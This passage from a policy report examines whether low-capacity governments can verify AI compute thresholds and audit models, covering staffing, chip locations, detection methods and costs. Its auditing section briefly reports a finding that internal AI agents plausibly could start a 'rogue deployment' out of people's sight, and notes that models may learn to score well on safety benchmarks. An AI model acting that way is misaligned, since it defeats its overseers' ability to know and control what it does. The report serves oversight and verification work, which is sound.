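where x is the country's figure, μ is the average of all the countries, and σ measures how widely they are spread around it. An average country gets 50, and a country's score can fall because others have improved. Inspection is different, because the amount of work does not depend on what other countries can do. If checking a data centre takes three engineers, a government with three can do it whatever its rank.

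Testing whether low scores predict failure would require comparing them with a record of which authorities had tried to check a threshold or audit a model, and which had got it right. Hardly any such record exists for frontier AI. The EU's powers to enforce its rules date only from August 2026, and no low-capacity state has a comparable law.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) comes closer to covering the tasks relevant to this report. For each jurisdiction, it records the strongest legal instrument on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluation and verification, prohibitions and monitoring, and reporting serious incidents. One of the twenty has no rules for general-purpose AI. Such a table can show where an authority lacks the legal power to demand a test, but an authority with that power may still lack staff to interpret the results.

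The scores don't show why a government has failed to act, and two forewords to the responsible AI index give different explanations. Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, argues that developing countries lack bargaining power because they depend on foreign models, infrastructure and capital. Dhar rejects the usual explanation that they need help to catch up, pointing out that Peru has written a comprehensive binding AI law. Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme also mentions bargaining power, but lists it after infrastructure, money, technical skills and overstretched institutions. If Opp is right, training and grants should raise the low scores. If Dhar is right, they would help much less, because training officials doesn't make a small market more valuable to developers.

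### Offices, staff and money

Bangladesh's national AI policy, released in early 2026, proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems, and an oversight committee with some of the powers of a court. Chowdhury and Das, both former Bangladeshi civil servants, expect one of the bodies, the National Data Governance Authority, to start with about a dozen officials on loan from the government's technology division, most of them with no background in machine learning. This is a forecast rather than a count. The country's main government databases cannot yet exchange information, and seven new bodies could overload such an administration, a danger that Pritchett and colleagues call premature load bearing.

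Ghana launched an AI strategy in October 2023, but the cabinet did not approve it until February 2026. Chowdhury and Das report that the Responsible AI Office promised in the strategy still did not exist in April 2026. Rwanda approved its policy in April 2023 and had not opened its Responsible AI Office three years later. Indonesia, which has far more people and money than either country, still lacks the ethics council that its 2020 strategy called for.

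Rwanda's policy would cost an estimated $76.5 million over five years. As of 2023, the government had mobilised $1.2 million, less than 2 percent of that. That was the policy's first year, so the figure shows a slow start but is a poor guide to funding today. Iida and colleagues report that Rwanda has since signed an agreement with the Gates Foundation for an AI Scaling Hub, one of several African centres meant to attract investment and start new AI projects. The share of Rwandans with internet access also rose from 26 percent in 2020 to 62 percent in 2024. A government that can do this could probably open a small office if it wanted one badly enough, so the delay may reflect its priorities as much as its capacity.

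Rich governments have also been late in setting up regulators. The AI Act gave EU members until August 2025 to designate the national authorities that enforce much of the law, but Chowdhury and Das, writing in April 2026, report that only eight of 27 had formally done so. The technical standards that companies need to prove compliance were also not finished by their deadline. The missing national authorities matter less for frontier models because the Commission supervises those itself, but the delays are a reason not to treat an office that has not yet opened as proof of low capacity.

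Chowdhury and Das put the staff of the Commission's AI Office at about 140. The 36 people in its evaluation unit would test frontier models on behalf of 27 countries. New York's new office had one full-time employee in September 2026. Ten states could together match the size of the EU's evaluation unit by supplying four specialists each, and most governments could afford the salaries.

Specialists would be harder to find. Lawyers Hub estimates that 3 percent of the world's AI talent lives in Africa, where universities offer few specialised courses and low pay drives people abroad or into remote work for foreign companies. It concludes that most African countries would need to join with neighbouring states to control data, compute and rules. West Africa already has a binding regional framework for data, which gives it a legal basis for sharing staff, something other parts of the continent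 lack.

Budgets are hard to compare because governments tend to announce money for AI as a whole. Ethiopia set aside 1.13 billion birr (about $7.7 million) for AI investment in 2025, and India has committed almost $1.3 billion over five years to AI infrastructure. Neither figure shows how much a regulator can spend. In sub-Saharan Africa, 29 countries have an AI strategy or are preparing one. Iida and colleagues found a commitment to monitor risks in 13 countries' strategies and a detailed method for assessing them in only four, so most of these governments have not yet decided what a risk budget would pay for.

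Some small states are trying to build testing bodies. Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that Eswatini, which has little more than a million people, wants its businesses to depend less on assessments made elsewhere. A checklist would count the centre from the day it opened, before it had assessed anything.

A government short of specialists may turn to the companies it will have to regulate. Chowdhury and Das write that Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy drew on a Google report that recommended putting cloud services first, and that Google committed $2.1 million to the strategy's development. Google sells cloud services, so it stood to gain from that advice. The help may still have been useful, but a regulator that relies on a company for expertise will find it awkward to challenge that company's figures.

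Officials are learning about AI by using it, but everyday chatbot use does not teach them how to design a model audit. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, based on a survey of 60 economies, found that government use of AI is often informal, limited to single tasks and ahead of any official guidance. It also found persistent problems with skills, data quality and oversight.

### Where the AI chips are

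A state's legal reach over AI training depends partly on whether the chips are on its territory. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted where six large American and Chinese companies offered AI chips for rent, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. These companies divide their services into cloud regions, each a cluster of connected data centres near a named city. Customers have to choose a region, so the companies' websites show which chips each region offers. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. AI chips were available in 101 of these regions, spread across 30 countries. China and the United States had 49 of the 101.

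They then sorted countries by the age of the chips. The 17 countries in the "Compute North" had Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, or its successor, the H100, which are best suited to training. The 13 countries in the "Compute South" had only the older V100, which is slow for training but adequate for running finished models. The remaining countries, the "Compute Desert", had no AI chips for rent from any of the six companies.

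The labels only roughly match geography and national income. India was classed as North, while Switzerland and Taiwan were classed as South. Norway, Belgium and the United Arab Emirates were classed as Desert, along with every African country except South Africa.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that governments in the North could require an audit of a developer's data and algorithms before training starts in a local data centre, and that governments in the South could require one before a company runs a model locally. Poor countries in the Desert have little prospect of using chips to gain influence over developers. The argument concerns jurisdiction, though, and the census did not cover whether any of the 30 governments had people who could carry out such an audit.

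The concentration may last. Experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues explained that developers can send a training job to another continent with little loss of performance, so cloud companies gain by gathering their best chips in a few places. Distance matters more for running a model, because a voice assistant, for example, responds more slowly if the computer is far away. If this continues, more countries will acquire chips that serve local users than will ever host frontier training, and their governments will have more use for rules about deployed models than for a compute threshold.

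A later Oxford census, described in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, added three European companies, for a total of nine. It found 225 cloud regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, had AI chips. Of those countries, 24 had hardware for training models and nine had hardware only for running them.

The later census covered more companies, so the rise from 30 countries to 33 does not reliably measure growth. It found AI chips in only one South American country, Brazil, whereas the earlier census also found them in Argentina, Chile and Peru. China's total fell from 27 regions to 22. Companies may have retired old chips, or the researchers may have changed which chips they counted.

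Both censuses leave out private clusters, which companies build for their own use or rent to a single customer. Meta trained its early Llama models on such clusters. The first census also omitted Google's own AI chips and government supercomputers, so it shows no AI chips in Finland, although the country's LUMI supercomputer has nearly 12,000.

A region also counts the same whether it has a hundred chips or fifty thousand. Cloud companies treat their chip numbers as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts interviewed could or would give a figure. A government therefore cannot tell from either census whether a site on its territory is large enough to cross a compute threshold.

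Construction since 2023 has made the first map out of date. It showed no AI chips in the Emirates and one region with old chips in Malaysia, but companies have since built or begun large sites in both countries. India's government has acquired 38,000 AI chips, according to Iida and colleagues, against an initial target of 10,000. Kazakhstan started up a national supercomputer in 2025, and Armenia planned one for 2026. Lawyers Hub reports large projects in Morocco and Egypt, though Africa still has less than 1 percent of the world's data-centre capacity. Publicly owned chips should be the easiest for a weak administration to monitor, because the government can require disclosure from anyone who uses them.

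### Who operates the data centres

A company that runs a data centre abroad also answers to its home government. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that US companies operate 48 percent of them, weighted by investment value. They use investment as a proxy for computing capacity and call the result an initial estimate. The dataset covers projects from announcement onward, so it is not a count of chips already running.

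Richardson and colleagues conclude that the US government could use American operators to apply its rules to chips already abroad, which export controls can no longer reach. They also conclude that other governments may find that a data centre on their own soil gives them less control than they expected. The later Oxford census is consistent with this. It found that only the United States, China and a few European countries had AI chips in data centres run by domestic cloud companies, although it did not cover small local providers.

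An American data-centre operator knows who rents its chips and may already collect that information for the US government, so a low-capacity host state could ask for the same reports instead of building its own system. But the operator might refuse if US law or a customer's contract forbade disclosure, and the host would then have to decide whether to threaten a large investor. Asking for less may avoid that confrontation. Norway, for example, requires data-centre operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capacity and the work they do, which a registry clerk can handle without an AI specialist.

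## Engineering estimates of what it takes to check a compute threshold

A register of data centres is useful for checking a compute threshold only if officials know which sites are large enough for a training run that crosses it. They can work this out with simple arithmetic from the speed of the chips, their number and the length of the run. By this calculation, a developer can cross the EU's threshold at a site that draws only about 3 megawatts, but the best public evidence suggests that satellite images reliably reveal only sites above 10 megawatts.

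### Two ways to estimate training compute

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer may estimate training compute from the model or from the hardware. For most large language models, the first method comes down to

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training material. The 6 is there because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The European Commission (2025) gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. It took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, less than a hundredth of the EU's main threshold.

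The hardware method uses

C = N × H × U × L

where N is the number of chips, H is the top speed of each chip in FLOP per second, U is the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and L is the length of the run in seconds.

Outsiders rarely know how many parameters a model has or how many tokens it was trained on, because companies treat these numbers as trade secrets. They are more likely to learn about the hardware, so a government checking a developer's compute figure will usually start there.

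Even when a developer reports its compute honestly, the figure is approximate. The European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent, so a model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have taken 10.4 × 10^24 and be over the threshold. An inspector's estimate can be off by a third and still be useful, because the developer's may be off by nearly as much.

### How many chips and megawatts a run needs

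An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training. If a developer achieves 40 percent of that speed, each chip completes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California, New York and South Korea, then needs about 32,000 chips, and a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,200. With more time, a developer needs fewer chips to reach 10^26 FLOP, about 29,000 over 100 days or 16,000 over 180 days.

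In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) allow about one kilowatt of electricity per H100, which puts the 90-day runs at 32 and 3.2 megawatts. These figures may be a little low, because a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. With H100s rated at 700 watts, the runs would draw 45 and 4.5 megawatts.

By January 2026, the H100's share of Nvidia's AI revenue had fallen to less than a tenth, and the newer B300 brought in most of that revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A B300 is about 2.25 times as fast as an H100, so roughly 14,000 B300s can do the work of 32,000 H100s.

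To compare sites with different chips, researchers count in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* estimates that a site in New York state has 20,000 H100-equivalents running on 16 megawatts, or 0.8 kilowatts each before cooling. The B300 rows below use this figure, and the H100 rows use one kilowatt. All four rows assume a 90-day run at 40 percent of top speed.

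| Chip and number format | Chips for 10^25 FLOP | Power | Chips for 10^26 FLOP | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 3,200 | 3.2 MW | 32,000 | 32 MW |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,600 | 1.6 MW | 16,000 | 16 MW |
| B300, 16-bit | 1,400 | 2.6 MW | 14,000 | 26 MW |
| B300, 8-bit | 700 | 1.3 MW | 7,000 | 13 MW |

The hardware needed to reach a compute threshold depends as much on the number format as on the chip. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which a chip processes about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can reach the same threshold in the same time with about half the hardware.

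Chips also keep getting more energy-efficient. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's site in Nebraska runs about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts each. It projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each. At 0.44 kilowatts each, even a 10^26-operation run using 8-bit numbers would need about 7 megawatts.

Such a site is still expensive. Epoch AI estimates a capital cost of $38 million per megawatt of computing equipment, including the building. At that rate, the B300 site for a 16-bit run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $100 million, and the one for 10^26 FLOP about $1 billion. In a poor country, either would be among the largest private investments of the year, so at least one official would very likely have heard of it.

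### What satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for an international limit on training. They divide enforcing such a limit into three problems: stopping the misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips within the monitoring system, and finding hidden chips. They expect monitoring to remain feasible even if the limit falls, because inspectors can watch individual chips and, as a last resort, have a site switched off. New chips are also traceable, because very few companies can make them. Hidden sites are the weak point, because smaller data centres are harder to distinguish from other buildings.

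The difference is mostly in the cooling. A 10-megawatt site needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled machines, which look odd beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A one-megawatt site can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or supermarket. A 0.1-megawatt data centre fits into a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But in every row of the table, the site for a 10^25 run falls in the size range the program missed, while the site for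 a 10^26 run is above the limit.

Researchers can also start from chip sales. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. These counts are probably in H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's usual unit. Of the remainder, 1.1 million belonged to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder could also be traced, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100-equivalents could support about thirty simultaneous 16-bit runs of 10^26 FLOP, though nobody suggests that one owner has them all.

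Owners are also easier to identify than locations. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had located only 15 percent of these chips, and a company may keep its chips in several countries.

These limits matter most to a government looking for sites in another country. A host state searching its own territory can also use other organisations' records.

### Records that a weak administration can use

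| Source | Legal power needed | Skill needed | Common false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity connections | Access to the supplier's list of large customers | Sorting by size, then a site visit | Cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, smelters, hospitals |
| Customs entries | Permission to share customs data with the AI authority | Recognising chip and server models | Ordinary servers, goods in transit |
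| Building and air-quality permits | Usually none beyond existing planning law | Reading plans and generator lists | Ordinary data centres, projects that stall |
| Cloud customer records | A duty on operators to report large customers | Adding up chip-hours, checking identities | Customers who run models without training them |
| Chip location checks | A condition in import licences or sales contracts | Computer security, and the chip maker's help | Slow connections, chips moved for repair |
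| Foreign notifications | An agreement with the other authority | Reading the notice | Models trained in another country |
| Public satellite catalogues | None | Comparing images over time | Cryptocurrency mines, warehouses, unfinished sites |

Electricity use is the best thing to check first, because the supplier meters every customer and is state-owned in many countries. A data centre draws roughly the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring gives false positives for AI training, so a court might not accept an electricity bill as evidence of a training run.

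False positives are less of a problem on a small grid. A 3-megawatt customer is one of a great many in the United States, but in a country with a peak demand of 300 megawatts it accounts for 1% of that demand, and the grid's engineers probably know its manager. An official could visit every customer of that size in a few weeks. Cryptocurrency mines are easy to recognise from inside because their machines don't need the fast cables that connect AI chips to one another. A data centre with its own gas turbines would not appear on the supplier's list, but it would need fuel and usually a permit.

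Imported chips pass through customs before anyone uses them. They usually come in servers of eight, so 3,200 H100s arrive as 400 servers. By Epoch AI's cost estimates, the computing and network equipment for a 16-bit run of 10^25 FLOP on B300s is worth about $70 million, which would stand out in a small country's import statistics even if it came in many shipments. Tariff headings don't separate AI servers from ordinary ones, so someone has to read the model numbers on the invoices. A permit rule can require importers or exporters to supply this information, as Malaysia's does for exports of American AI chips.

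Smuggling can defeat this method. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that smuggled chips may leave no formal records for investigators to follow. A customs service that misses smuggled phones and cigarettes will probably miss chips too, although the chips still need a site with electricity to run.

In the United States, a data centre usually needs an air-quality permit that lists the number and power of its backup generators. Epoch AI uses these lists to estimate a site's size, but warns that plans change and that the generators sometimes cover only part of the load. Many governments require no such permit, or keep the permits on paper in a district office. These governments could still tell planning clerks to forward any application that includes a new substation and a long row of generators.

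Cloud companies' billing records are the most useful source for checking a compute threshold. According to Ansari, the companies also record what kind of chips a customer used, how the chips were connected, and the power use and network traffic. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a few firms hold a large share of the customer records.

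An official can use the bills to check whether a customer could have crossed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If a developer runs H100s at 40 percent of their top speed for 16-bit numbers, reaching the threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours. At full speed with 8-bit numbers, which nobody achieves in practice, it takes 1.4 million. A customer that used fewer than 1.4 million H100-hours therefore cannot have crossed the threshold on the chips covered by the bill. One that used 10 million might have, and the official should ask what it was doing. This test needs only a bill and simple arithmetic, and it would clear most customers without anyone looking at their data or code. For newer chips, the official would first need to convert the hours into H100-equivalents.

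In October 2023, a US executive order similarly required cloud companies to report very large clusters and check the identity of foreign customers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari considers the order evidence that governments can administer such reporting, although nobody tested whether the reports were accurate when customers had a reason to lie.

A chip could also report its own location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which servers around the world exchange signed messages with the chip and time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's message must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Anyone who extracts the secret key that the chip uses to sign its messages can defeat the method by making another device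 answer in the chip's place. The method requires new chips or an added processor, so a small state would depend on the manufacturer to provide it.

Scher and Thiergart's low-technology alternative is available now. Inspectors visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. A small country could learn to do this quickly, if the operator lets its inspectors in.

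Foreign notifications, such as those developers send to the European Commission, cost almost nothing to use but cover only what a developer has told a foreign authority. The Commission must keep business secrets confidential, so another government would need an agreement to see the details. A notice might also concern a model trained in another country, and would then help a market state more than a host state.

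Public catalogues of data centres based on satellite images have improved quickly. Epoch AI estimates that its own catalogue covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a likely range of 30 to 79 percent. Its researchers start from news reports and permits, then look for cooling equipment, generators and a substation in satellite images. Free images show land clearing and new buildings, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires paid images. The researchers' estimates of a site's electricity supply for computing are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time.

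The catalogue is least complete where a low-capacity state most needs help. Most of its sites are in the United States, and Epoch AI says the catalogue may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, though a 10^25 run needs far less power than that. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also concentrates on very large sites. Heat images show whether a site is operating but not what its computers are doing. In December 2025, SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images, published one of a large operating data centre in Rockdale, Texas, owned by a bitcoin mining company.

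### Proving what ran on the chips

A government that has found a 30-megawatt AI data centre knows that someone could train a frontier model there, but the operator may instead be using it to answer chatbot questions or train hundreds of small models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the task of checking that the declared work took place as described from that of checking that no undeclared work took place at this site or a hidden one. An inspector has to do both.

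Ansari describes software that recognised AI training in cooperating data centres with 95 percent accuracy, based on power use, network traffic and chip activity, across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work. A separate proposal would have chips count their own operations. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have them.

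Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the data centre logs everything its chips do, and inspectors rerun a sample of the logged work to see whether they get the same result. If the log is sound and the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a large training run, the operator cannot have hidden one. A rerun exposes the developer's code and data, so the inspectors need a computer centre that both sides trust. Few low-capacity states could build one that an American developer would trust.

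Baker and colleagues conclude that determined states could evade the technical methods until engineers have done much more research. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews closer to ready. These need no new technology, but they depend on insiders who know what the chips are computing. If a foreign company runs a site in a small country, the local employees may be guards and electricians who don't know. The people who do may work in California, where the host country can't interview them or protect them as whistleblowers.

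Even the best-informed outsiders depend on developers for information. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute of five leading developers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the estimate for OpenAI draws on the company's own disclosed power figures of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 a year later. These figures cover all of OpenAI's computing, so they would not show how much of it went into any one model.

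Even a perfect electricity meter would not measure the compute that counts under EU law. The European Commission excludes failed experiments and safety tests, although both use electricity. It includes the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even data the developer discards, and the developer may have generated that data in another country months earlier. An estimate based on a site's electricity use can therefore be higher or lower than the legal figure, and only the developer's own records can reconcile the two.

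Even a weak administration can use hardware records to show that some runs did not cross a compute threshold. The chips at a site and the hours they ran limit how much compute a run there could have used. If that maximum is below the threshold, no run that used only that site can have crossed it. If it is above the threshold, the authority has grounds to demand the developer's records but has not proved a breach.

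### Ways to stay below the threshold

A developer could split a training run among several sites. Ten sites with 3,200 H100s each could together complete 10^26 FLOP in about 90 days, and each would draw only about 3 megawatts. The sites would have to exchange a lot of data, which slows training, but engineers are reducing the slowdown. Scher and Thiergart worry about sites of around 5,000 chips and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Barnett suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic between sites, but thinks competent offenders might hide it.

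The incentive to hide a run this way depends on the law. Under a treaty that banned large runs, a government might gain a lot by hiding one. Current laws mostly require developers to document, test and report, which costs far less than running ten secret sites, so for now careless or disputed accounting is a more likely problem than a hidden run.

A company can split rented work among countries without hiding anything. If it rents 1,000 chips in each of three countries, it will look too small to matter to each host. Hosts could solve this by exchanging customer records, or by requiring operators to ask customers whether a job is part of a larger one. Requiring operators to ask is easier for a weak administration, but it relies on customers to answer truthfully.

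A developer can legally stay below the threshold by distilling a small model from a large one, because the European Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the large model. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters writes a trillion tokens of private training text. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on the text takes another 6 × 10^22. The total is about a fifth of the EU's threshold, even if training the large model took 10^26. An inspector could verify all these figures and still learn little about what the small model can do.

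Fine-tuning after the main training run counts towards the compute total in both the EU and California, but it may happen at another site. Barnett adds that some models become more capable when they run for longer on each question. This doesn't increase training compute, so a threshold based on training compute cannot account for it.

The most serious limit is that developers need less and less compute for the same result. Barnett cites estimates that the amount falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in about two years at the slow end, or about seven months at the fast end. A training run that now needs 32 megawatts would then need about 3, even without better chips.

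Lawmakers could respond by lowering the threshold, but the work of checking it would grow quickly. A weak administration can check the present thresholds mainly because they are high. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The proposal with the lowest limit would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s, which fit into two ordinary servers. A country that has one large data centre today could have hundreds of such clusters in universities, banks and hospitals.

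### The minimum a state would need

The figures below are estimates, because no government yet runs a unit of this kind whose budget could serve as a guide. They assume that the host state has up to ten AI data centres above one megawatt and checks each against the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. All the 90-day runs in the earlier table need more than one megawatt. A slower run could stay below one megawatt, since about 800 H100s can complete 10^25 FLOP in a year, but few developers would want to wait that long.

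| | Host state | State without large data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | Register sites above one megawatt; obtain electricity, customs and cloud customer records; enter sites; fine or disconnect an operator that refuses | Obtain electricity and customs records; enter a suspicious site |
| Staff | Five: two records analysts, a data-centre engineer, an AI engineer and a lawyer | Half of one official's time |
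| Equipment | Office computers, a shared database, portable power meters, bought satellite images | An office computer and free satellite images |
| Yearly cost | About $450,000 | About $40,000 |

The host's budget allows $300,000 for five people at $60,000 each, including office costs. It also allows $60,000 for 40 days of outside experts, $20,000 for about 50 satellite images, and $70,000 for travel, meters and software. Visiting each of ten sites twice, for a week each time, would take 20 weeks of the engineers' year. The other state's budget is $30,000 for half of one official's time and $10,000 for occasional expert help and travel.

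Pay is the most doubtful assumption. An engineer who understands frontier training could earn several times $60,000 at a technology company. If the host had to double every salary, its total cost would rise to $750,000. The records work needs only people who can use a spreadsheet and read an invoice, so the host could hire the AI engineer part-time or share one with its neighbours.

Ten sites could cover the $450,000 by each paying a $45,000 registration fee, which is about 0.05 percent of the cost of building even a 2.6-megawatt site. Fees are less reliable in a country with only one site, because the unit would then depend on the company it inspects.

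A state without large data centres has an easier job. Once a year, an official asks the electricity company for a list of customers drawing more than one megawatt, compares it with server imports, and looks at free satellite images of anything unexplained. In many small countries the list would have a few dozen names, most of them factories, hotels and water pumps. These checks would be enough to support a declaration that the country has no site large enough for a normal training run.

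The host state's larger budget buys a list of sites, an upper bound on the compute at each, and the names of the large customers. The state would still have to ask the developer or the European Commission how much compute went into a particular model. The budget also excludes litigation, and a single contested case against a large developer could cost more than running the unit for a year.

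## Joint tests of deployed models and what an audit requires

A government that cannot check how a developer trained a model can still test the model through an ordinary customer account. Between November 2024 and July 2025, the international network of AI safety institutes held three joint exercises to improve methods for this kind of testing rather than to judge the models. The methods have remained useful longer than the models' scores.

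### An audit from start to finish

The network now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), takes evaluators through a test step by step. It covers tests that software scores, because new evaluators will probably start with those.

Auditors begin by choosing a risk to test for and deciding how they will use the result. France's evaluation institute advises teams with little money to ask which results would change their next step, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Suppose a central bank wants to know whether a chatbot will help someone impersonate a mobile-money agent. If no result would lead the bank to act, it should spend its money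 on another test.

The auditors then write tasks or adapt them from a public benchmark, a ready-made set of test questions. They need to read some of the questions, because a benchmark may measure less than its title implies. If every good model gets nearly full marks, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. The questions may also have been in a model's training data, so tasks that the auditors write and keep private are more useful.

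The number of tasks limits what the result can show. If a model passes a share p of n tasks, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

on either side of p. If it passes all of them, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n in a larger test.

| Tasks | Margin of error if half pass | Highest plausible failure rate if all pass |
|---|---|---|
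| 10 | 31 points | 26% |
| 50 | 14 points | 6% |
| 156 | 8 points | 2% |
| 300 | 6 points | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 0.3% |

These figures assume that the tasks are a fair sample of what users will ask, which auditors can rarely show. A small test is much better at finding a failure than at ruling one out. If a model fails one in ten requests of a certain kind, a test of 30 such requests has a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one failure.

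Before the full run, the auditors try a few tasks to catch faults in their own software. They may also need to reword their instructions, since a failure caused by unclear instructions shows little about the model's abilities. NAAIMES advises them to make these adjustments on one set of tasks and report results only from another, because they may otherwise tune the test until it gives a flattering or alarming result. The auditors record the model's version, its settings and every answer, and compare the first results with the developer's published scores. A large difference may mean that the company serving the model is running a cheaper, weaker version of it.

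Auditors need a written scoring rule for each kind of task. If a user asks for help with a fraud, the model passes if it refuses and fails if it gives even partial help. It also fails if it refuses a harmless request. Auditors often use a second AI model as a judge because it can score thousands of answers overnight. People then score a sample of the answers, preferably without seeing the judge's scores, and the auditors compare the two sets of scores.

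The report should let readers check the method. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advice from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), favours sharing aims and methods, but not material that would help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards. NAAIMES's guidance does not cover how to interpret results. The central bank in the example would therefore have to decide for itself how many failures are too many, since software cannot make that decision for it.

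### What each level of access can show

| Access | How a government gets it | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, as a customer | An ordinary account | That the service gave a harmful or wrong answer | What the model can do without its safeguards |
| Black-box, safeguards off | The developer's consent or a legal power | What someone who defeated the safeguards could do | How the company trained the model or uses it internally |
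| Weights | A public download, or the developer's consent | Results that others can repeat on the same copy | How much compute and which data went into training |
| Internal records and staff interviews | The developer's consent or a legal power | Whether the developer's claims match its own records | Anything the developer did not record or show |

Most market states have only the first kind of access to the leading models. This access is enough to prove that a chatbot gave a user instructions for a fraud, but not that a developer followed its safety policy. A developer might also suspend an auditor's account for sending hundreds of requests about fraud, unless a law or agreement protects the auditor.

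If a developer has published a model's weights, auditors can keep their own copy, which nobody can change during the test. They can also train it further to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. They need their own or rented chips and have to set the model up correctly, since a mistake can make it look less capable than it is.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has had some of the deepest access of any outside evaluator. In May 2026, it reviewed the section on automating AI research in a risk report by the AI company Anthropic, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One weakness, which METR could not have found by questioning the finished chatbot, was a survey about the use of Anthropic's model. METR thought the survey was too small and too loosely worded to show much about risk.

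Developers also use models they have not released. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents (models that carry out tasks in steps, using other software) inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. A government limited to testing public products could not have tested those models.

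Even with deep access, auditors may not get a clear answer. Cotra (2026), of METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is ahead of the science, because companies seldom make claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra adds that a model may score well on a safety benchmark only because it learned to do so in training. A low-capacity state would be wise to audit narrow claims first, such as the claim that a model refuses requests in the national language for forged identity documents.

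### Three joint exercises

The network's members mainly learned from their November 2024 pilot exercise to agree on procedures in advance. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* quotes the lesson from the first two exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". Two governments that test the same model with different instructions may get different scores without either score being wrong.

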